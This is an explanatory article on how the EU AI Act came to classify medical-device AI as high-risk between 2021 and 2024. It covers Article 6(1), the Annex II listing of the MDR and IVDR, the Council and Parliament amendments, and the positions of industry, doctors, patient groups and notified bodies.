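# How medical devices were written into the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

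## How did the 2021 proposal make medical devices high-risk AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as "high-risk", and places light or no duties on most others. Most medical devices that contain AI are classed as high-risk. That classification dates from the first draft, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament spent most of the next three years amending the draft.

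The 2021 proposal had few rules of its own for medical AI and relied on existing medical device law.

### Device law before the AI Act

Two EU regulations cover medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (the MDR) applies to everything from bandages to pacemakers, including software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (the IVDR) applies to in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body. Under both, manufacturers must meet general safety and performance requirements, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, gather clinical or performance evidence, and monitor the product once it is on sale.

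Before a medical device can be sold, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the device's risk class. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). For most class I devices, the manufacturer does the assessment alone, declares that the device complies and puts the CE mark on it. From class IIa upwards, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation, often a commercial certification company, that a member state has designated for the task. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, for a sample of devices in most of classes IIa and IIb and for every device in class III. Class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments also need a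 notified body, but only for those aspects. Under the IVDR, which has classes A to D, manufacturers certify class A tests themselves unless the tests are sterile, and classes B, C and D need a notified body.

This arrangement follows the New Legislative Framework, a common EU model for product law. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the AI proposal, gives the history in a footnote. Early EU product laws, the "Old Approach", contained detailed technical requirements. From 1985 legislators confined new laws to high-level "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 added common elements for conformity assessment, for accrediting the bodies that do it, and for policing the market. By 2021 more than 20 sectors worked this way, including medical devices and toys. Transport mostly did not, partly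 because its rules rest on international agreements that the EU cannot change alone. This difference in drafting ended up determining how the AI Act would treat medical AI.

### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

Article 6(1) of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) made an AI system high-risk if it met two conditions together:

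- The AI is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex II, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity before sale.

Annex II had two lists of laws. The first, Section A, contained twelve, including the MDR at point 11 and the IVDR at point 12. A device therefore met the second condition if existing device law required a notified body for its class.

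The first condition is easy to apply to stand-alone medical software, which is itself a device, but harder to apply to AI built into a larger machine. Suppose an AI system controls the radiation dose in a CT scanner. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, explains that software that drives a device falls in the same class as the device, and a CT scanner is class IIb, so a notified body is involved. But the AI also has to count as a "safety component", which Article 3(14) defined as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Dose control would surely qualify, but a feature that sorts the scanner's worklist might not. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the trade association of the digital industry, asked for more detail on how to tell which components qualify.

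### What Section A meant

For products under Section A, the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2 of the European Commission's proposal would apply directly, on top of the sector's law. A provider would need a risk management system covering the AI system's whole life, and training, validation and test data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The AI system would have to log events automatically, come with instructions that let users interpret its output, allow a human to oversee and override it, and have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

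Section B listed the laws on aviation, cars, farm vehicles, marine equipment and railways. Under Article 2(2), only Article 84 of the AI Act, on evaluation and review, applied to AI in those products. The Commission would take the Chapter 2 requirements into account when it next wrote technical rules under each sector's law. A maker of diagnostic software would therefore have to comply as soon as the AI Act applied, while a carmaker would have nothing new to comply with until the Commission acted under car law.

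Medical devices were placed in Section A because their legislation was based on the New Legislative Framework. The headings of the two lists show that Section A was for such laws and Section B for the rest. In the proposal's one remark on medicine, in recital 28, the Commission observed that the stakes for life and health are particularly high in the health sector and that diagnostic systems should be reliable and accurate. This explains why the Commission wanted AI requirements for devices, but not why they should apply directly to a scanner and only indirectly to an aircraft, where the stakes for life are about as high.

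Applying the proposal directly to medical devices could have meant two approvals for one product, which Article 43(3) was meant to prevent. The manufacturer would go through the conformity assessment that the MDR or IVDR already required, and that assessment would also cover the proposal's Chapter 2 requirements. The same notified body would check compliance with both sets of rules, as long as the authorities had also assessed its independence and its competence in AI. The manufacturer would draw up one set of technical documentation (Article 11(2)) and one declaration of conformity (Article 48(3)). Device law would also govern emergency exemptions, which let a country admit a product before its assessment is complete (Article 47(6)).

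The single procedure would still have involved more work, because Article 43(3) also brought in several passages from Annex VII, the proposal's own procedure for notified bodies. These gave the notified body full access to the training and test data and let it demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests did not satisfy it. Where necessary, it could also make a reasoned request for the source code. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the manufacturer would have to retrain the system before applying again. It is less clear how this would fit with the MDR's practice of sampling documentation. Recital 63 stated that the AI requirements should not affect the "specific logic, methodology or general structure" of the sector's assessment, which suggests that sampling would have continued.

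### A lung-nodule detector and a fertility app

Some software analyses chest CT scans and marks lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, for a radiologist to examine. Its purpose is diagnostic, so it is a medical device. Under Rule 11 of the European Union's device classification rules, in Annex VIII of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

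Software that marks possible nodules and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist probably belongs in class IIb. A literal reading of the classification rule points to class III, because a missed nodule can become an incurable cancer. But MDCG 2019-11, the European Commission's published guidance on medical software, classifies software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much the output contributes to the decision. It reserves class III for software that itself diagnoses or treats in a critical situation. A manufacturer that described the intended purpose narrowly might argue for IIa. Devices in all three classes need a notified body, so whichever class applies, the software meets both conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act and is high-risk.

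Besides the clinical evidence and the quality system, the notified body would then check whether the training scans were representative of the patients on whom hospitals would use the software. It would also check that the instructions stated the level of accuracy, and that the design helped radiologists stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If the manufacturer later changed the model in a way that affected compliance, the software would need a new assessment, unless the manufacturer had planned the change and the first assessment had covered it. Clifford Chance's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a law firm's briefing for the device industry, listed this rule on changes among the key issues for self-learning products.

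The same European Commission guidance gives, as an example of class I, an app that uses a statistical algorithm to estimate a woman's fertile days from her temperature and cycle dates and so help her conceive. The app could well have counted as AI in 2021, because the proposal's definition included "statistical approaches". But the manufacturer certifies a class I device on its own, so the app does not meet the second condition and Article 6(1) does not apply. The manufacturer would still be bound by the MDR, but not by the Chapter 2 requirements unless the app fell under Annex III, the separate list of uses that are high-risk whatever product law covers them. In 2021 that list had almost nothing medical in it beyond the dispatch of emergency services.

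Few products could avoid high-risk status this way. Morrison Foerster's *Software as Medical Device in Europe* expected a significant portion of stand-alone medical software to fall in classes IIa to III, since most of it informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment. So Rule 11, which legislators wrote for device law in 2017, probably did more to determine how much medical software would be high-risk AI than anything the Commission drafted in 2021.

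### "High-risk" for devices of medium risk

Device law grades risk on a scale, and people usually describe class IIa as medium risk and reserve "high risk" for class III. Article 6(1) of the AI proposal had a single threshold, the involvement of a notified body, which the MDR requires even for class IIa devices. A class IIa program and a class III program would therefore both be high-risk under the AI Act and face the same Chapter 2 requirements.

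The European Commission addressed the mismatch in recital 31. It wrote that high-risk status under the AI Act should not necessarily mean that the product counts as high-risk under its own sector's law. It cited the MDR and IVDR in particular, because they provide for third-party assessment of "medium-risk and high-risk products".

Recital 31 protected manufacturers only from the argument that a class IIa device belonged in class III because the AI Act classified it as high-risk. It did not exempt them from any of the AI Act's requirements, nor could it, since a recital explains a law's articles and cannot create exemptions from them. The only flexibility was within the requirements. Several depended on the system's intended purpose, so "appropriate" accuracy could mean something different for a low-stakes tool than for one that detects strokes.

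### Why the Commission wanted a general law

The European Commission could instead have changed the MDR and IVDR themselves. Its explanatory memorandum listed a "sectoral, 'ad-hoc' approach" as the second policy option, between voluntary labelling and a general law for high-risk AI. The Commission chose the general law, with voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI. The memorandum does not compare the sectoral and general options point by point, but the Commission's reasons are fairly easy to infer.

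The first was the nature of the technology. The Commission argued that AI may be embedded in any product or service and that some member states were already considering national rules, which threatened to split the single market. It wanted to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, for example by setting data requirements to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Commission's impact assessment added that EU law had no definition of an AI system, and that product safety law was technology-neutral and covered the safety of the final product as a whole. This suggested that the AI Act would deal with risks specific to AI, and the sector's law with the safety of the whole product.

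The Commission proposed a new Machinery Regulation on the same day as the AI Act, to fit with it, but proposed no matching revision of medical device law. An earlier Commission report on safety and liability had named the laws on machinery, radio equipment and general product safety as priorities for review, but not the MDR or IVDR. Timing may also have played a part, since the MDR only began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the AI proposal.

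The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus perhaps €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These are averages over all high-risk AI, so they are of little use for estimating the costs for a device that a notified body already assesses.

The case for a general law looks weaker for devices than for sectors with no rules on software. The European Commission described the proposal's requirements as necessary for risks "not covered by other existing legal frameworks", yet the MDR already required risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale, and it had specific provisions on the reliability of software. The proposal's clear additions were its detailed requirements on training data, logging and human oversight. Article 43(3) merged the two procedures but did not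 remove the overlap in requirements. By August 2021, DIGITALEUROPE was warning of "misalignment and duplication" with the MDR and IVDR.

Under Article 85 of the proposal, most of the law would have applied 24 months after it entered into force, leaving device makers little time to prepare. The Commission proposed no later date for medical devices, though the 2024 law gave them one. The provisions on notified bodies would have applied after three months and those on penalties after twelve. Software already on sale by the 24-month date would have come under the requirements only if its design or intended purpose later changed significantly.

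## What did the Council and Parliament want to change for medical AI?

The Council's and Parliament's positions both kept medical devices in Section A. The Council wanted to let manufacturers meet the AI requirements through procedures they already ran under device law, and to give everyone three years to prepare instead of two. Parliament kept the two years, but wanted compliance with device law to count as compliance with the AI Act where the laws overlapped. It also wanted to add some health uses outside device law, such as patient triage, to Annex III.

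### What governments wrote in 2021

In September 2021 a Commission official explained Article 6 and Annex II to the Council's working party on telecommunications, which was examining the proposal. *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021) gave recruitment and medical devices as examples of high-risk AI, so governments knew early on that the law would cover devices. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then asked for written comments on the first 29 articles within two weeks.

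The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a partly redacted table of comments from 17 governments. Slovakia objected that the Commission's impact assessment had no detailed analysis to rule out overlap with sector laws, and gave medical devices as its example. It did not ask for an exemption and, if anything, wanted a wider law, because it thought wearables, implants and voice assistants might already threaten health and fundamental rights although product law did not cover them. That gap in coverage is doubtful for implants, because the MDR covers any implant with a medical purpose. Slovakia proposed no wording and blamed the short deadline.

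Poland had the opposite worry. It argued that any AI in medicine could in theory pose a "risk of harm to health", so the criteria in Article 7 might make all medical AI high-risk and "stifle" medical technology. This fear was somewhat exaggerated, because Article 7 let the Commission make additions to Annex III only within eight listed areas, none of which was healthcare as such. But Spain wanted to drop that restriction, and Portugal gave AI assistants that offer medical advice as an example of what the eight areas might miss. Spain's change would have let the Commission add health software that device law doesn't regulate.

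A French suggestion to narrow the proposal's definition of AI could have mattered more to device makers. The definition included "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as expert systems that apply rules written by specialists. France suggested deleting these, or at least doing so for products under Annex II, which already had their own laws. A program that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, using a knowledge base that pharmacists compiled by hand, would then have stayed under the MDR and outside the AI Act.

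Other governments raised concerns without singling out devices. Sweden wrote that new rules should not overlap with existing ones. The Czech Republic doubted that the EU needed a general law, and suggested deleting the whole part on high-risk systems unless the Commission could justify it. Malta wanted the main responsibility for an AI system to fall on its maker rather than on the manufacturer of the product that contained it. In a second table of comments, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland warned that classifying risk by sector could catch products with little or no risk.

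None of the 17 governments in the first table commented on the MDR and IVDR entries in Annex II, at least in the published version. The governments that mentioned medicine mostly used it to illustrate a more general complaint.

### The presidency drafts

Slovenia's partial draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), covered Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. Slovenia rewrote Article 6 to clarify its logic and narrowed the definition of AI to exclude traditional software. By then the Czech objection to a general law had little chance, because telecoms ministers had confirmed at an informal meeting in October that they supported the "horizontal" approach.

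France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, redrafted the remaining articles and presented the first complete text on 17 June. The Czech Republic took over in July and asked governments to choose between options on four disputed matters (the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security), but not on overlap with product law.

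The Czech presidency did, however, use device law as a model. The second part of its third draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 23 September 2022), greatly expanded Article 36, on changes to a notified body's designation, and based the new text on the MDR. It also aligned Article 31(3) with the MDR. Under the MDR, a notified body that plans to stop its work must warn manufacturers a year ahead, and their certificates can remain valid for nine months if another notified body agrees to take responsibility.

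Device makers would have gained little from this directly, since their notified bodies are designated under the MDR or IVDR anyway. The Council planned to involve notified bodies for only one type of stand-alone AI system, remote biometric identification. The presidency also added a paragraph to Article 83 to stop companies from bypassing the law, again modelled on the MDR, but dropped it before the final version.

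In the same draft, the presidency wrote that a system is not AI if it only executes rules that people have defined. This narrower definition would have excluded a dosage calculator with a fixed formula from the Act. The presidency counted logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning, so the Act could have covered a score that predicts heart attacks from a regression on patient data. France did not get its exception for products under Annex II, because logic- and knowledge-based approaches stayed in the definition.

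### The general approach of December 2022

Ministers adopted the Council's general approach on 6 December 2022. It kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022, document 14954/22).

The Council split the Article 6(1) test into two paragraphs, one for AI that is itself a product and one for safety components. The Commission had made the test depend on whether the *product* needed a third-party assessment. The Council wrote that a component was high-risk "if it is required to undergo" one, and "it" could mean the component alone. On that reading, software that controls the dose in a CT scanner might not be high-risk unless a notified body had to assess the software separately. The Council probably did not intend this, since recital 30 still referred to the assessment of "the product in question".

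The Council added an exception under which an Annex III system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The exception did not cover medical devices, so a class IIa program with a marginal role in diagnosis would still have been high-risk. The Council therefore answered Ireland's objection for recruitment software but not for medical software.

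The changes most useful to manufacturers were in the articles on risk and quality management. In the Commission's text, only banks could make the Act's risk management part of procedures they already had. The Council extended this to any provider that sector law required to manage risk (Article 9(9)), and did the same for quality management systems (Article 17(2a)). A device maker could then run one risk process and one quality system, as long as they covered everything the AI Act required. Small companies could also submit "equivalent documentation" in place of the items on the Act's detailed list, unless the authority found it inappropriate, but device law would still have required the full technical file.

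The Council also softened the data requirements, so that data sets had to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". This matters for a product like the lung-nodule detector because radiologists often disagree about what a scan shows, and a large set of labelled scans will always contain some mistakes.

Two recitals dealt with devices specifically. In recital 54a, the Council addressed companies that take on the provider's duties by altering an AI system already on sale. It wrote that Article 16(2) of the MDR should continue to apply. Under that provision, importers and distributors who translate the instructions or repackage the product are not treated as having modified the device. It would not have helped a manufacturer who retrained a model.

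The Council made a more substantial addition to recital 63 because device law and the AI Act treated risk differently. Under device law, a manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible, but can sell a device with serious remaining risks if the benefit to patients outweighs them. Article 9 of the AI Act required the remaining risk to be "judged acceptable" and did not mention benefit. A nodule detector that raises many false alarms might satisfy device law because it finds more cancers, but look doubtful under Article 9. The Council wrote that the AI requirements should be "without prejudice" to the device framework's risk management logic and benefit-risk assessment, and should take them into account.

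Recital 63 had no binding force of its own, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals cannot justify departing from a law's articles. But "acceptable" is a vague word, and the recital could well have led a court or a notified body to weigh benefits when applying that word. The recital could not have released a manufacturer from a clear duty, such as designing the software to keep logs. The Council would have had to put the principle in an article to give manufacturers certainty, but it did not.

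Under the Council's version of Article 85, the Act would have applied 36 months after its entry into force instead of 24, with no separate date for medical devices. The Council also postponed the provisions on notified bodies, from three months after entry into force to twelve. The interval between those provisions and the main requirements therefore grew only from 21 months to 24, so a manufacturer who had to wait for a notified body to qualify may have gained closer to three months than a year.

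### From Parliament's committees to the vote of June 2023

In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees led the work jointly, and their co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were responsible for drafting the text. Other committees gave opinions, including the Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety, which adopted its opinion in April 2022 with Susana Solís Pérez as rapporteur. On health, that committee was mainly concerned with software outside device law. The MDR covers only products with a medical purpose, which leaves out hospital management systems, many fitness apps and the systems insurers use to process health data. The committee wanted the Act to treat such AI as high-risk, which went much further than anything in the Council's text.

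The opinions of the industry and legal affairs committees dealt mostly with issues common to all high-risk systems, such as accuracy and transparency, so they affected medical devices only as part of that group.

The draft report that Benifei and Tudorache published the same month added patient triage (deciding which patients need care first) to Annex III, along with systems that determine eligibility for health and life insurance. Parliament kept both when it adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It also added healthcare services to the entry on public authorities that use AI to decide who may receive public benefits, but it did not take up the health committee's broader category.

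Much triage software is probably already a medical device, and would be high-risk under Article 6(1) if its class required assessment by a notified body. The new Annex III entry on emergency triage mattered most for systems that Article 6(1) would not cover. For example, Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals build devices for their own use, under certain conditions, without a notified body's assessment. An emergency triage system built this way would not meet the Article 6(1) test, but it could be high-risk under Annex III.

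For products, Parliament narrowed Article 6(1) slightly, so that an AI system would be high-risk only if its required third-party assessment related to "risks for health and safety". This could have excluded some radio equipment, which may need a third-party assessment for its use of the radio spectrum. It would have changed almost nothing for medical devices, because their notified bodies already assess health and safety.

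### Parliament's answer to overlap with device law

Parliament proposed a bigger change in a new paragraph of Article 8. Where a law in Section A already addressed one of the AI Act's requirements, that requirement would count as fulfilled, as long as the sector's law covered the AI component. MedTech Europe (2022), the device industry's trade association, had asked for almost the same wording in its reaction to the general approach. Under Parliament's text, requirements that the sector's law did not address would "be incorporated into" that law, where applicable.

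The first part addressed duplicate requirements, a problem the Commission's single assessment procedure had left open. But Parliament did not specify who would decide whether device law already addressed a requirement. The MDR requires risk management for the safety of patients and users, while Parliament's Article 9 also covered risks to fundamental rights. A manufacturer could have argued that complying with the MDR satisfied Article 9, and an authority could have replied that it satisfied only the part on safety.

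The part about incorporation is harder to interpret. It resembles the indirect arrangement for Section B, yet Parliament left devices in Section A. The EU would have had to amend the MDR to incorporate anything into it, and Parliament set no date for this. Parliament also did not make clear whether manufacturers would have to meet the missing requirements in the meantime. Neither institution formally proposed moving devices to Section B, though this was the closest either came.

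Parliament and the Council were close on other points. Parliament also let providers combine the Act's risk and quality management with what sector law already required. It asked for data to be "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose.

Parliament wanted notified bodies to meet minimum cybersecurity requirements, and wrote in a recital that member states should encourage the designation of enough notified bodies to certify products on time. It also wanted to replace these bodies' right to request source code with a right to access the trained model and its parameters, which they could use once other ways of checking had proved insufficient.

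Parliament added a fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 29a. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation would have had to work out whom the system would affect, how it might harm their rights, and what to do about it. The duty covered only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A hospital would therefore have had to carry out the assessment for a triage system, but not for a nodule detector that was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

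The right to an explanation that Parliament proposed in Article 68c had no such limit. It would have let a patient ask the hospital what part the detector had played in a decision that seriously affected their health.

### The three texts compared

| Point | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR and IVDR | Section A | Section A | Section A |
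| Article 6(1) test | Product needs third-party assessment | Same, with ambiguous wording for components | Assessment must relate to health and safety |
| Exception for minor uses | None | Annex III only | Annex III only |
| Overlap with device law | One assessment and one technical file | Also shared risk and quality systems; recital on benefit-risk | Also shared systems; requirements already in device law count as fulfilled |
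| Data free of errors and complete | Required without qualification | To the best extent possible | Vetted for errors, as complete as possible |
| Patient triage in Annex III | No | No | Yes |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | No | Yes, but only for Annex III systems |
| General start date | 24 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| Separate date for devices | No | No | No |

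## What did industry, patient and health groups ask for?

Device manufacturers wanted compliance with the MDR or IVDR to count as compliance with the AI Act wherever the requirements overlapped, and one of their associations wanted to move devices to Section B. Doctors, consumer groups and health campaigners wanted more uses of AI in health and insurance to be classified as high-risk, and the doctors explicitly defended high-risk status for devices. Patient organisations said little on record about devices.

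### The industry case against double regulation

Industry associations opposed separate AI rules for devices before the Commission had proposed any. In September 2020, COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT products, said existing device law made a new framework unnecessary (COCIR 2020). In an analysis of that law, COCIR (2021) called the MDR and IVDR adequate in combination with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). MedTech Europe (2020) argued that many rules for device software already applied to AI in healthcare, because it is mostly a tool inside other products.

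After the proposal was published, the associations focused on limiting the requirements it would add. In its consultation response of 6 August 2021, MedTech Europe (2021) objected that the definition of AI would cover any medical device software, and that most of this software would be high-risk because it already needed a notified body. It also said the requirements were "thematically similar" to those of device law but different in detail. A manufacturer might therefore end up with two notified bodies and two sets of technical documentation for one product.

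The Commission had written Articles 11(2) and 43(3) to prevent duplication, and MedTech Europe acknowledged that duplication was not the aim. But the fear had some basis, because a device's notified body could check the AI requirements only if the authorities had assessed its competence in AI. The Commission did not say what a manufacturer should do if its notified body did not meet that condition.

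The German medical technology association, BVMed, had published a similar paper four days earlier, with more concrete examples. It pointed out that "statistical approaches" also describes what pocket calculators and spreadsheets do. A monitor that measures a patient's pulse, compares it with reference values and gives a warning might have counted as AI. BVMed also thought the high-risk class was too broad, because it covered both software that gives a doctor one more piece of information and a robot that operates on its own. It expected authorities to supervise devices twice after sale, once under each law.

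BVMed concluded that companies should not have to do extra work where the MDR already met or exceeded the AI Act's minimum requirements. MedTech Europe's December 2022 request was based on the same idea.

COCIR made the most radical request. Its undated infographic on the proposal, *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry*, called for moving the device regulations to Section B and amending the safety and performance requirements of device law instead. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree guidance on device law, would then fill in the details. Manufacturers would have had no new AI duties until the EU changed the MDR and IVDR. COCIR predicted that compliance costs would rise by 30 to 40% and that conformity assessments would take three times as long as in the United States, but it gave no source for either figure. It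 also complained that even a digital thermometer's fever alert would be high-risk. The Council's narrower definition of AI would probably have excluded such an alert, which usually follows a rule that people have written.

### "Deemed to be fulfilled"

In a reaction published on 7 December 2022, the day after ministers adopted the general approach, MedTech Europe asked that AI Act requirements be "deemed to be fulfilled" to the extent that a law in Section A already addressed them. The request covered the technical requirements of Chapter 2, the duties of providers and users, and the rules on monitoring after sale, incident reporting and market surveillance. It would therefore also have addressed BVMed's complaint about double supervision.

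MedTech Europe thought the Council had made the law less clear by dealing with part of the overlap between device law and the AI Act in recitals. It found three possible readings of recital 54a. Device law might prevail because it was specific to devices, the AI Act might prevail because it was specific to AI, or the more detailed rule might prevail in each case.

MedTech Europe also wanted authorities to accept notified bodies designated under the MDR and IVDR for AI assessments, provided these bodies demonstrated adequate resources and expertise.

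MedTech Europe also wanted the law to allow intermittent or retrospective human oversight. Article 14 required that people could oversee a system "during the period in which the AI system is in use", which MedTech Europe feared might mean during each actual use. With an insulin pump that adjusts the dose while the patient sleeps, for example, a doctor could review the night's doses in the morning but could hardly supervise each one. MedTech Europe also wanted people to intervene only where they could do so safely, and its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation* warned that excessive intervention could make some devices malfunction.

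In February 2023 the association and 13 other industry associations sent MEPs a letter that, according to MedTech Europe (2023), called for an AI Act that did not overlap or compete with existing law.

A letter to the trilogue negotiators, the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), followed on 14 June, the day of Parliament's vote. Medtech Insight's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?* reported that the signatories included MedTech Europe, COCIR and 11 other health organisations. MedTech Europe (2023) described them as representing patients, healthcare professionals and industry. They welcomed Parliament's plan to treat overlapping duties as fulfilled and warned that without it the Act might create "two-track systems", one for the AI component and one for the rest of the device.

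The signatories also called the Commission's demand for error-free and complete data "neither practicable nor desirable" for tests under real-world conditions. They feared the demand would hinder the use of real-world data, which come from everyday care and often contain gaps and mistakes. BioWorld's *Medtech Europe, others voice concerns regarding EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that medical professional societies shared this concern.

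Some of the letter's requests were less typical of manufacturers. The signatories wanted patients and other lay users to have the same protection as professional users, and they wanted stakeholders to meet regularly with the new AI Board or Office. The health and patient groups probably influenced these requests. On overlap with device law, however, the letter closely followed the industry's position, which the patient groups endorsed by signing.

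By March 2024, the associations had turned to the Act's implementation. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) asked for Commission guidelines well before the end of the transition period and for AI standards that matched existing device standards. COCIR (2024) wanted the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group to align their work, and warned of longer certification and higher development costs.

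### Doctors, consumers and health campaigners

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) represents national medical associations. In its feedback on the proposal, CPME (2021) wrote that patient safety required high-risk status for devices. It also welcomed the single assessment under device law because this would limit the extra burden on manufacturers. CPME and MedTech Europe both wanted one procedure, but CPME wanted it to include all the AI requirements and add further ones. It proposed independent AI auditors, similar to financial auditors, and "high quality" oversight by people with the necessary skills. It also said that doctors who followed the instructions and their training should be fully indemnified if something went wrong.

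CPME (2022) also asked Parliament's legal affairs committee to restore the duty to run a quality management system and the authorities' access to source code, both of which the committee's draft opinion had deleted. But it opposed a new "trustworthy technology assessment" because doctors would have had to help complete it. In May 2022 CPME (2022) proposed ending the exemption for AI systems already on sale, arguing that 24 months was enough time to comply. Device makers would then have had to bring existing software into line, which could have been expensive.

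In *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021), the European consumer organisation BEUC called for third-party assessment of every high-risk system. This would have changed little for high-risk devices, which needed one anyway, but would have mattered more for Annex III, to which BEUC wanted to add AI that sets insurance premiums. Like industry, BEUC thought it was unclear how the AI Act and the MDR would combine into one process without overlapping, and it suggested that the medical field might need tailored rules. During the trilogues, it preferred Parliament's text to the Council's on most points, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*.

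Health Action International, a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam, made the most detailed case for stronger safeguards. In its paper *Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector*, van Oirschot and Ooms (2022) called the line between high-risk and other health AI arbitrary, because it depended on the purpose the manufacturer declared. A class I fertility app, for example, would move to class IIb if the manufacturer intended it for contraception. Hospital staffing software, fitness apps and most AI for discovering medicines would not be high-risk.

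Their main request was a "Healthcare" category in Annex III. They also wanted providers and users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, health equity and access to care, both before and after sale. They asked for explainability requirements so that doctors could see how a system reached its predictions.

MedTech Europe complained that the Act covered nearly all device software, and Health Action International complained that it left out much health software. Both complaints were largely correct. They concerned different sets of software, because much of the software used in healthcare is not a medical device.

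### Could device notified bodies assess AI?

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, set out its members' views in *European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). It opposed a separate accreditation under the AI Act, which it thought would add administrative work but no expertise. It also opposed splitting a product's assessment between an AI notified body and a device notified body, arguing that the AI specialists would not understand the device's safety requirements. On this point its members' interests matched those of manufacturers, though notified bodies also stood to lose business if specialist AI bodies entered the market.

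In December 2022, the association Team-NB warned in *The designation of notified bodies under the upcoming Artificial Intelligence Act* that manufacturers with AI devices already on sale might have nobody to process their change requests while notified bodies waited for a new designation. It proposed adding AI to the scopes for which the authorities already designate notified bodies under the MDR and IVDR.

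Team-NB was less convincing in arguing that its members were already competent. It wrote that notified bodies had developed a systematic approach to assessing AI devices, but also that the regulatory pathways for such devices lacked an "established and systematic approach". It agreed that assessing AI required more technical expertise, and in 2021 it had said that attracting AI experts was the major challenge for everyone involved.

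Van Oirschot and Ooms doubted whether notified bodies had enough expertise and capacity, but did not question their independence. They cited research showing that the number of approved AI devices had surged while the number of notified bodies was falling, and asked for investment in these bodies. Criticism of the bodies' independence came in June 2023, when Health Action International's *European Parliament Plenary Vote on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) advised MEPs to support stricter criteria on conflicts of interest and expertise. It justified the criteria by saying that the independence and expertise of device notified bodies was "often disputed", but gave no source or example.

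Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which is an obvious reason for concern about its independence. But the MDR already has rules on impartiality, and Health Action International did not explain why they were inadequate for AI. The doubts about expertise had better support, because Team-NB partly shared them.

### What patient organisations said

The European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group of nearly 80 patient organisations, published its position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, in October 2023, four months after Parliament's vote. The paper drew on a survey of 146 patient organisations, which were enthusiastic about more accurate diagnosis but named biased and unrepresentative data as a major risk. 82% of respondents wanted patients and healthcare professionals to have a substantial role in developing and introducing AI tools.

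The Forum recommended "full and harmonised implementation" of the MDR, the IVDR and the coming AI Act. This suggests it saw the laws as complementary, but it took no position on Annex II, notified bodies or duplicate requirements.

A lack of money may explain some of this silence. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Milana Trucl, European Patient’s Forum*, the Forum's policy officer said that many patient organisations could not afford enough staff to follow every policy area. The fund, a collaboration between foundations, paid for some of the Forum's training on AI and also supported Health Action International's 2022 analysis.

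A few patient groups joined wider campaigns. The Swedish Asthma and Allergy Association was one of 118 signatories of a statement on Article 6 that Amnesty International (2023) published. But the statement was about the Council's and Parliament's exceptions to high-risk status, which applied to Annex III, not to medical devices.

### Did device law already cover the risks of AI?

Industry had a strong case where the AI Act repeated general duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, but a weaker one on training data.

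Team-NB made the argument best, pointing out that manufacturers already had to show, with clinical data, that a device remained accurate and safe throughout its life. It counted bias and human oversight among the safety issues its members assessed. Van Oirschot and Ooms countered that the MDR had no provisions specific to AI. Both can be true, because a general duty to prove safety can cover bias without naming it.

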